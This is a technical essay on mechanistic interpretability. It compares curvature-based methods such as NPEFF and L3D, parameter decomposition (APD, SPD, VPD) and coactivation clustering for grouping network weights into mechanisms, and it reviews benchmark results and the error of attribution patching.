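### Two mechanisms on the same input

NPEFF and L3D differ most when an input uses several mechanisms at once. Suppose that mechanisms a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) both add to the same single output (own example and arithmetic, as in the rest of this subsection). On an input that uses both equally, the gradient of the output is a + b = (1, 1), and the Fisher matrix for squared error is

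(a + b)(a + b)ᵀ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]].

The separate matrices of the two mechanisms add up to aaᵀ + bbᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. No weighted sum of aaᵀ and bbᵀ can produce the off-diagonal couplings of 1, and the best fit has an error of 71%. To fit the input exactly, NPEFF needs a third component, with h = (1, 1), although the network has only two mechanisms. Gradient clustering also needs a third group, because it assigns each input to only one group.

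L3D does not have this problem. The gradient on this input is a multiple of a + b, so L3D can represent it using a and b with equal coefficients. L3D can also use coefficients of opposite sign, for instance when one mechanism raises the output and the other lowers it.

With several outputs, NPEFF can sometimes represent the combination. Let mechanism a change the outputs along a vector p and mechanism b along a vector q. The Fisher matrix for squared error is then

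‖p‖²aaᵀ + ‖q‖²bbᵀ + (p·q)(abᵀ + baᵀ).

If p and q are orthogonal, the last term disappears and the two components fit exactly. For a classifier, the covariance of the two sets of logit changes under the predicted probabilities replaces p·q. With only two classes, this covariance is never zero if both mechanisms affect the prediction. So on the review task, NPEFF cannot exactly represent an input as a sum of two different components. Its advantage over gradient clustering on this task comes from approximate fits.

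Any two independent directions can reconstruct every gradient in their plane, so only L3D's limit on the number of active directions can make it return the correct pair, a and b, rather than another pair. Suppose 25% of inputs use a alone, 25% use b alone and 50% use both equally. Exact reconstruction then takes an average of 1.5 active directions per input with a and b, but only 1.25 with a and a + b. If the limit were 1.25, L3D would fit the data better with the second pair and would return one correct mechanism and one false merge. If the relative strengths of a and b varied between inputs, a + b would rarely match a gradient by itself, and the correct pair would need fewer active directions.

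The signs of the inputs can cause a false split in both methods. In the additive network θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with inputs of 1 or −1, the gradients lie along (1, 1) on some inputs and along (1, −1) on the others. Both methods can fit these gradients with two components that are never active together, even though the network uses both weights on every input.

Both methods return directions to which the outputs are sensitive, rather than parts of the weight vector. For example, in a chain with output u·v, where u = 2 and v = 0.5, the gradient is (0.5, 2), while the weight vector is (2, 0.5). Both vectors involve the same two weights, so we can still identify the group from the gradient, but we could not remove the mechanism by subtracting the gradient direction from the weights.

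### What random references average out

Chrisman and colleagues note that a gradient at the original weights may poorly predict the effects of larger weight changes. They hope that the random references will "average out the effects of any non-convexity in the loss landscape", but acknowledge that some directions may be too non-convex for the method.

For squared error, we can work out what the references do (own derivation). Let y be the reference output and e = f(x) − y the output difference. The gradient of ½‖f(x) − y‖² is Jᵀe, where J is the matrix of output derivatives on input x. Averaging the outer product of this gradient with itself over the references gives

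E[Jᵀe eᵀJ] = JᵀSJ, with S = E[eeᵀ].

S is the second moment of the output differences e. Along any parameter change d, the curvature of the averaged matrix is the mean of (e·Jd)², so the matrix is positive semidefinite. It has the same form as the Gauss-Newton matrix, with S in place of the curvature of the loss.

This formula does not include the network's second derivatives, so the references have no negative curvature to average out. The references also cannot provide information about larger weight changes, because every gradient is computed at the same weights. Whatever reference it uses, L3D therefore misses effects that begin at second order, such as the effect of w₁·w₂ when both weights are zero.

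The hope would make more sense if L3D used full Hessians with the references as targets. But averaging over references would then leave the residual term Σₖ(fₖ(x) − ȳₖ)∇²fₖ(x), where ȳ is the mean output. This term is generally zero only for inputs whose output equals the mean.

The references do change the weight that each output and input receives. S equals the covariance of the reference outputs plus the outer product of f(x) − ȳ with itself. If a single output has variance 1 over the data, S is 1 for an input with the mean output and 10 for an input whose output is 3 above the mean. Inputs with unusual outputs therefore have larger gradients, whereas NPEFF scales each input's matrix so that all inputs have equal weight.

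An output that never varies contributes nothing to the gradients. For example, let a network have outputs u·x and (v − w)·x, with all three weights equal to 1. The second output is always zero because v and w cancel, so e is zero for that output with every reference, and the gradients for v and w are zero. The Fisher matrix still gives both weights curvature x², since changing either one alone would change that output.

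When a network has several outputs, random references can also help separate mechanisms. If a and b change the outputs along p and q, the gradient is (p·e)a + (q·e)b. Different references give different mixtures of a and b, even on the same input, unless p and q are parallel.

The best evidence that local gradients can be enough comes from the network that squares its inputs. When Chrisman and colleagues moved its weights along one direction, the output for the corresponding feature changed much more than the other outputs. Large steps began to affect the others too, but still much less.

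### What per-input data cannot settle

Suppose a network has one output and always uses two mechanisms, represented by vectors a and b, in the same proportion. Every gradient is then a multiple of a + b, and every Fisher matrix is a multiple of (a + b)(a + b)ᵀ (own derivation). Any other pair of vectors with the same sum would produce the same gradients and Fisher matrices, so neither more inputs of the same kind nor a better algorithm can recover a and b separately.

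Having several outputs does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. If two orthogonal mechanisms of equal strength each control their own output on every input, the Fisher matrix under squared error is always a multiple of the 2×2 identity matrix. Any rotated pair of directions then fits equally well, even without averaging over inputs.

If we define mechanisms by joint use, two computations that always run together in fixed proportion are one mechanism. The distinction between them still matters if we want to predict what the network will do on new inputs, where only one of them may be active. Inputs that activate only one can also help to separate them, as the images of pure digits and pure patterns did in the previous section's experiment.

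Rare mechanisms are still hard to find because they appear in few inputs. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, a mechanism used on one input in 10,000 appears about five times. NPEFF scales every Fisher matrix to norm 1, which stops inputs with large matrices from hiding those with small ones. But a component for this mechanism can then lower the total squared error by at most about 5. With 512 components, there are about 98 inputs per component, so a component that improves the fit on a common group of inputs will often reduce the error more (own arithmetic).

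### Per-input full Hessians

The full Hessian of a single input contains second derivatives that neither method uses, and these can separate computations that are always active together. Take a network with output u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ and all weights equal to 1 (own example and arithmetic). Each product is a path that fails if either of its weights is missing. All four weights have the same gradient, so the per-input Fisher matrix couples them equally. But the second derivative of the output is 1 for two different weights in the same path and 0 for weights in different paths.

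In the full Hessian, however, the output error multiplies this second derivative, so the label decides whether it helps:

| Label | Output error | Normalised coupling within a path | Normalised coupling between paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With label 1, a cut-off of 1.5 separates the weights into the two paths. With label 2, all the couplings are equal. With label 3, each weight is coupled only to the weights of the other path. Decomposing such matrices across inputs could therefore find groups that reflect the labels. Using the behavioural loss would avoid this, but at the original weights its Hessian is just the Gauss-Newton matrix.

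We could decompose the second derivatives of the outputs directly, without labels. NPEFF's algorithm would not work on them, because they have negative as well as positive curvature, and a sum of matrices hhᵀ with nonnegative coefficients cannot represent negative curvature. They can also take much more memory to store. For a sum of 1,000 products like u₁v₁, the matrix of second derivatives has rank 2,000, whereas the per-input Fisher matrix under squared error has rank 1 and can be stored as one vector (own arithmetic).

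## Tests of curvature-based grouping on networks with known mechanisms

Unlike NPEFF and L3D, parameter decomposition methods split the weights into pieces that sum to the original weights, and then group those pieces into mechanisms. We can therefore run a controlled test of curvature by keeping the pieces fixed, grouping them once by curvature and once by another measure, and comparing both groupings with the known mechanisms.

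### From gradient attributions to ablation

The earliest of these methods is attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), by Braun and colleagues. Chrisman and colleagues note that it decomposes the parameter values themselves. Each candidate mechanism is a vector with one entry for each weight. Training pushes these vectors to add up to the original weights and to be simple, meaning that they consist of low-rank matrices in few layers. It also pushes the k most important vectors for each input to reproduce the original network's output on that input.

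APD estimates importance with gradient attributions. It uses a backward pass to compute each output's gradient, whose dot product with a candidate vector is the first-order effect of scaling that vector. The sum of the squares of these products over the outputs is the vector's Gauss-Newton curvature on a given input for squared error (own derivation). Gradient attributions therefore miss whatever the per-input Gauss-Newton matrix misses.

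Redundant weights are one case (own example). Suppose a network outputs u + v, capped at 1, and u = v = 1. The sum is 2, so small changes to the weights don't affect the output, and every gradient and curvature is zero. Removing either weight alone also leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0, so the network needs one of them.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced gradient attributions because they often approximate causal effects poorly. APD also required a good guess for k, and each candidate took as much memory as the whole network. The newer method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, a number between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

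m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and trains the masked network to produce the original outputs. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays in place. If g = 0, SPD can remove any fraction of it, in any combination with others. A penalty on g pushes the predictions down, so a high value should remain only where the network needs the subcomponent. In the example above, u and v can't both have g = 0, because some masks would then remove both. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares the procedure to Jenga, in which players take out blocks while the tower has to stay up.

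Random masks can miss the most damaging combinations, so the next method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for masks that change the output as much as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two pieces that push the output in opposite directions and cancel. VPD should count both as important because removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not. In a forum post about the method, they write that adversarial ablation seemed important for finding the subcomponents that really matter for the output.

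Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. The importance values behind this count are estimates, and they are more reliable under some masks than others. Random masks raised the model's validation loss from 2.71 to 2.84. With masks found by adversarial search, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps but over 25 after 160. The team doubts that complete robustness is desirable but has not settled how much a good decomposition should have.

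The pieces can also contain errors before grouping starts. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activation was strongly positive along the subcomponent's input direction and one when it was strongly negative. No clustering method can undo such a false merge. The pieces also depend on the random seed. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent to its most similar counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. They suggest there may be many equally faithful decompositions instead of a single correct one.

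### Grouping by coactivation

A subcomponent lies in one weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers consists of several subcomponents. The SPD experiments used toy networks with known mechanisms, where the groups were obvious. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method that clusters subcomponents by how often two of them are causally important at the same token position (coactivation).

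Their method looks for the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the network uses. Let k be the number of groups, sᵢ the number of token positions that need group i, and rᵢ the group's total rank. A position needs a group if the causal importance of at least one member exceeds a threshold, normally 0.01. The cost of a grouping is

Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ).

Naming one of k groups takes log₂ k bits, and αrᵢ stands for the number of bits needed to describe the matrices in the group. The user chooses α. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs, choosing at random but with a strong preference for merges that give the shortest total description. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the grouping at which merging stopped shortening the description.

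For two rank-one subcomponents and a large k, a merge lowers the cost if

n log₂ k > α(s₁ + s₂ − 2n),

where n is the number of positions that need both (own derivation). The left side is the saving from naming one group instead of two. The right side is the cost of including an unneeded subcomponent wherever the network needs only one. If s₁ = s₂, this becomes the rule for choosing α that Bushnaq and colleagues give. Their general formula for the cost of a merge uses the symbol for n where it needs the number of positions that require either subcomponent, since the rule does not follow otherwise.

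The choice of α decides which grouping error is more likely. With 10,000 groups, two equally frequent subcomponents merge at α = 1 if the network needs the second at more than 13% of the positions where it needs the first. At α = 10, the overlap has to exceed 60%. Subcomponents with very different frequencies usually stay separate. If the network needs one at 1,000 positions and another at only 10 of those, they merge only if α is below 0.13, even though the network never needs the second without the first (own arithmetic).

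The coactivation matrix is a sum over inputs, like the averaged Fisher matrix, but its entries are counts and can't cancel. It would join θ₁ and θ₂ in the additive network with inputs of 1 or −1, even though their coupling averages to zero. It still loses information about sets of three or more subcomponents. Suppose one network's four inputs use subcomponents {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and none, and another network's four inputs use {1, 2, 3}, {1}, {2} and {3}. Every subcomponent appears twice and every pair once in both networks, so their coactivation matrices are identical (own example). The clustering method can distinguish them because it computes a merged group's count from the individual positions.

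Each subcomponent goes into exactly one group, so two mechanisms cannot share a subcomponent. Two subcomponents may share weights, which allows some circuit superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clustering, because they found most subcomponents interpretable without it.

### Ten ways to measure affinity

Mayner tested whether a Fisher-based measure groups subcomponents better than coactivation does. He kept the decompositions fixed and changed only the affinity, the score for how strongly two subcomponents belong together. He expected the Fisher measure to do better and named it as the primary method before running the test. The write-up, shared on Goodfire's site, has not been peer reviewed. The archived copy has no text under the method and discussion headings, and its limitations section lists none. The write-up also wrongly expands VPD as "variational" parameter decomposition.

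The main test used 20 published checkpoints (saved versions of trained networks and their decompositions). All the networks were small residual MLPs, feed-forward networks in which each layer adds its result to a running total. Fifteen were decomposed with SPD (five each with one, two and three layers) and five with VPD (all with two layers). The correct groups were derived from the parameters by counting subcomponents that served the same target feature as one mechanism, even if they were in different layers.

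He scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of items. If P pairs are together in both the reported and the correct grouping, then

ARI = (P − E)/(M − E),

where E is the value of P we would expect by chance, and M is the average of the numbers of pairs that each grouping puts together. A perfect result scores 1 and a random one about 0. If the correct groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4} and a method returns {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the ARI is −0.5 (own arithmetic). Every method received the correct number of groups.

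The second score, pairwise AUC, is the probability that a random pair from the same mechanism has a higher affinity than a random pair from different mechanisms. It does not involve clustering, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Affinity | ARI | Pairwise AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous coactivation | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Coactivation, threshold 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| Coactivation, threshold 0.01 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
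| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Tangent-field | 0.211 | 0.870 |
| Conditional Fisher | 0.096 | 0.658 |
| Shuffled control | −0.001 | 0.501 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.422 |
| Hellinger | −0.014 | 0.711 |
| Identity-G, a control without direction | −0.021 | 0.449 |

Continuous coactivation uses the causal importance values as they are, while the other two versions first convert them to 0 or 1. It beat Fisher cosine in 99.6% of comparisons over a range of cluster counts, so its lead did not depend on knowing the number of groups.

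K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix, has a high AUC but a low ARI, possibly because wrong pairs greatly outnumber correct ones. If 200 subcomponents form 100 mechanisms of two each, there are 100 correct pairs and 19,800 wrong ones. With an AUC of 0.942, a correct pair scores below about 1,150 wrong pairs on average, which is enough to ruin many clusters (own arithmetic).

K-FAC's average also combines very different scores for the two kinds of decomposition. Its ARI was 0.80 on the VPD networks, which implies an average of only about 0.06 on the SPD networks (own arithmetic). Mayner scored only the input matrices of the VPD networks, because the output matrices had failed a quality check. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether K-FAC did well because of VPD or because the task was smaller.

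### What Fisher cosine measures

The exact definition of Fisher cosine is unknown. Mayner describes it as output-gradient geometry and gives no formula. We might expect it to be the normalised coupling from the averaged Fisher matrix, which is itself a kind of cosine. But a measure that compares only the direction in which two subcomponents change the outputs would fit the same name and can give a different result. Suppose that each subcomponent changes one output by a fixed amount whenever the network uses it, and has no effect otherwise (own example, for squared error):

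| Two subcomponents | Coactivation | Similarity of output direction | Normalised coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, same output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same inputs, different outputs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate inputs, same output | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Another of his tests suggests that Fisher cosine is closer to the third column than to the fourth. He built cases where he could control the direction of each mechanism's effect on the output and the correlation between the mechanisms' triggers (the conditions that activate them). When the effects pointed the same way and the triggers were independent, coactivation scored 0.484 higher in ARI than Fisher cosine. Mayner had predicted this weakness, which normalised coupling should have to a lesser degree. If two mechanisms in the example above run independently, each on 5% of inputs, their normalised coupling is only 0.05 (own arithmetic).

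The AUC of 0.422 on the published networks is also surprising. If each feature has its own output, subcomponents that serve the same feature should change the same output on the same inputs, so both output direction and normalised coupling should separate the mechanisms fairly well. But Fisher cosine ranked correct pairs slightly below wrong ones. Perhaps the features partly share outputs, or the measure contains a step that removes the useful information. Without the formula, the result is evidence against this measure but only weak evidence against grouping by the Fisher matrix in general.

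### What the labels favour

The labels on the published networks may favour coactivation. They assign subcomponents to features, and a subcomponent is causally important mainly when its feature is present, so subcomponents with the same label should be important on the same inputs almost by definition. SPD and VPD also train subcomponents to be necessary on as few inputs as possible, so the test compares coactivation with other measures on subcomponents designed to have clear patterns of use.

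Grouping by output effects did better than grouping by coactivation on a second benchmark, which has 27 planted decompositions whose correct grouping is known by construction. Fisher cosine reached an ARI of 0.361 and K-FAC 0.314, while both versions of coactivation that Mayner tested scored about zero. However, coactivation had a pairwise AUC of 0.474, so the causal importance values contained almost no information about the groups. Mayner had required an AUC of at least 0.60 for a comparison with coactivation to count, and he treats the result as a check on the measuring instrument, not as evidence that Fisher is better.

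Across all the cases with controlled angles and triggers, Fisher cosine scored an average of 0.161 higher than coactivation, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.026 to 0.336. This average depends on how many cases of each kind the designer includes, so these cases also do not show which measure would work better on trained networks.

None of these tests isolates the effect of averaging over inputs. Coactivation and Fisher cosine record different things on each input, and both then reduce the data to one number per pair of subcomponents. To test averaging, we would have to compare groups based on a curvature measure's per-input values with groups based on the same measure's mean. Conditional Fisher may come closer to such a test, since its name suggests that it uses only some of the inputs, and it did better than Fisher cosine on both scores. But it has no published formula either.

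### The 67-million-parameter language model

Mayner also compared affinities on the language model that VPD had decomposed. Nobody knows this model's true mechanisms, so he measured how well the clusters preserved its predictions. He calculated the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the original model and those of versions that kept only some of the clusters. The score is the area under the curve of this divergence against rank, so lower is better.

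The original plan required training, validation and test texts from different documents, but the dataset did not record which document each sequence came from. Mayner therefore wrote a new protocol that separated the sequences themselves, and fixed it before calculating any test results. Validation data selected 1,024 clusters. On the test sequences, every other affinity had a larger area than continuous coactivation:

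| Affinity | Area above that of continuous coactivation |
|---|---|
| Identity-G, a control without direction | 0.0070 |
| K-FAC | 0.0109 |
| Fisher cosine | 0.0113 |
| Tangent-field | 0.0129 |

The control lost by a smaller margin than any of the three gradient-based measures. If the score reflected only how well the clusters match real mechanisms, this would mean the gradient information made the clusters worse. But the score may also depend on other properties of the clusters, such as their sizes. The shuffled control could have helped test this, but its clusters produced no valid score.

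VPD trains its causal importance values to predict which subcomponents we can remove without changing the output. The score also resembles this training, because the test removes subcomponents and measures how much the output changes. Coactivation therefore has an advantage, which is relevant if we want to compress the model but does not show that the groups are mechanisms.

Two further tests covered specific behaviours, closing brackets and choosing a possessive pronoun. Each test selected clusters for the behaviour, then measured how much the log-probability of the correct token fell without them (necessity) and how much of it they restored on their own (recovery). For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the coactivation clusters reduced the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, while removing the K-FAC clusters reduced it by 1.8. On their own, the coactivation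 clusters restored almost all of the log-probability and the K-FAC clusters almost none.

However, removing the coactivation clusters also did more damage to unrelated text. On the bracket test, the KL divergence on that text was about 6 nats higher than when the tangent-field clusters were removed. A false merge could produce this pattern. If a cluster combines the pronoun mechanism with parts that the model needs for all text, removing the cluster will damage every prediction, and the cluster will also restore the pronoun better than the pronoun mechanism alone could. Mayner gave more weight to the loss of necessity and recovery, and concluded that the geometric measures should not replace coactivation in this model.

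### The missing comparison

None of the ten affinities uses the full Hessian, so the experiment can't show whether the residual term would have improved or worsened the groups. No published study appears to group the parameters of one network with both the full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix. Hong and colleagues compared the two matrices on the same networks, but for influence estimates. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* uses only the Gauss-Newton matrix, at a point where it equals the full Hessian.

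The published toy networks would be suitable for comparing the full Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix because the networks' mechanisms are known. The comparison would need to use the training loss, since the two matrices are equal at the original weights under the behavioural loss. It would also need networks with several layers, because the matrices do not differ within one layer of a plain ReLU network.

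### Small changes and complete removal

Curvature describes small changes around the trained weights, whereas causal importance depends on the effect of removing pieces partly or completely. This difference could explain some of coactivation's advantage, but Mayner did not test it separately. The best available evidence on how far curvature can predict larger changes comes from work on activations.

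Activation patching replaces one activation in a network with its value from another input and measures the change in the output. Because a separate run for every part of a large model is expensive, researchers often multiply the output's gradient by the change in the activation instead, which is called attribution patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error of this shortcut. If M is the output score, a the activation and δ its change, then

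M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Adding the second requires one more backward pass.

This applies to parameters too, at least for one subcomponent at a time (own derivation). A rank-one subcomponent UVᵀ adds U(V·a) to its layer's output, where a is now the activation entering the layer. Removing it therefore has the same effect as a patch with δ = −U(V·a) at each token position. The first term of the expansion gives the gradient attribution, and the second gives the curvature along the subcomponent.

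In these experiments, M is the log-probability of the correct next token, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss. H therefore contains both a Gauss-Newton part and a residual part. Zhang and Wang do not separate them, so their results apply to the full second-order correction and do not show which matrix to choose.

The tests covered models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, relative to the range of true effects. The model must choose the right person in a sentence in the name task and recall a fact in the fact task. The last column gives the results of dividing the change into five smaller steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature at each one.

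| Model and task | Gradient only | One step with curvature | Five steps with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Using curvature at the starting point helped in most cases, and taking five steps usually helped more. Neither version reduced the error much on the fact task. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to a change too large for the quadratic approximation.

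A logistic function shows how this can happen (own example and arithmetic). Suppose the output is σ(s) and removing a part lowers s from 2 to −8. The output falls by 0.88. The gradient alone predicts a fall of 1.05, which is fairly close. Adding the curvature at s = 2 raises the prediction to 5.05, because the quadratic approximation keeps bending downwards while the real function levels off near zero. Splitting the change in s into five equal steps, and recomputing the gradient and curvature at the start of each, gives 0.92.

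For smaller changes, curvature can show when a gradient estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient term and flag a part if the ratio is above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but its gradient estimate ranked only 27th. Its ratio was 1.32, and the curvature correction moved it up to 12th.

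The curvature has to include the rest of the network, but some earlier corrections used only the second derivative of the activation function at the unit. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the model's output differed from that second derivative by a factor of 2 to 66, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. The second derivative of a single GELU unit therefore poorly predicts how the output will change when we remove the unit.

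Zhang and Wang also tried setting activations to zero, which is closer to what SPD and VPD do than replacing them with values from another input. In three models, the correction reduced the error by roughly 78–90% for this and two other kinds of change. The weight pieces in SPD and VPD may still produce changes of a different size.

A larger gap is that these experiments change one part at a time, while grouping depends on how parts work together. Patching two parts at once adds a coupling term to the expansion, which Zhang and Wang leave out because the number of pairs is too large. We can see why this matters by comparing the chain u·v·x with the additive network a·x₁ + b·x₂ (own example and arithmetic). Let all weights and inputs be 1 and use half the squared change in output as the loss:

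| Weights removed | Gauss-Newton estimate for both networks | True loss in the chain | True loss in the additive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The estimate is exact for single weights in both networks, but for the pair it is exact only in the additive network. If we subtract the two single-removal losses from the joint-removal loss, we get −0.5 for the chain and 1 for the additive network, so joint removal distinguishes two networks whose Gauss-Newton matrices on this input are identical.

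Coactivation does not distinguish them on this input either, because both networks need both of their weights. Mayner planned to compare interactions directly in the language model, but the comparison produced no result because it required 256 matched pairs in each condition and the coactivation clusters provided none.
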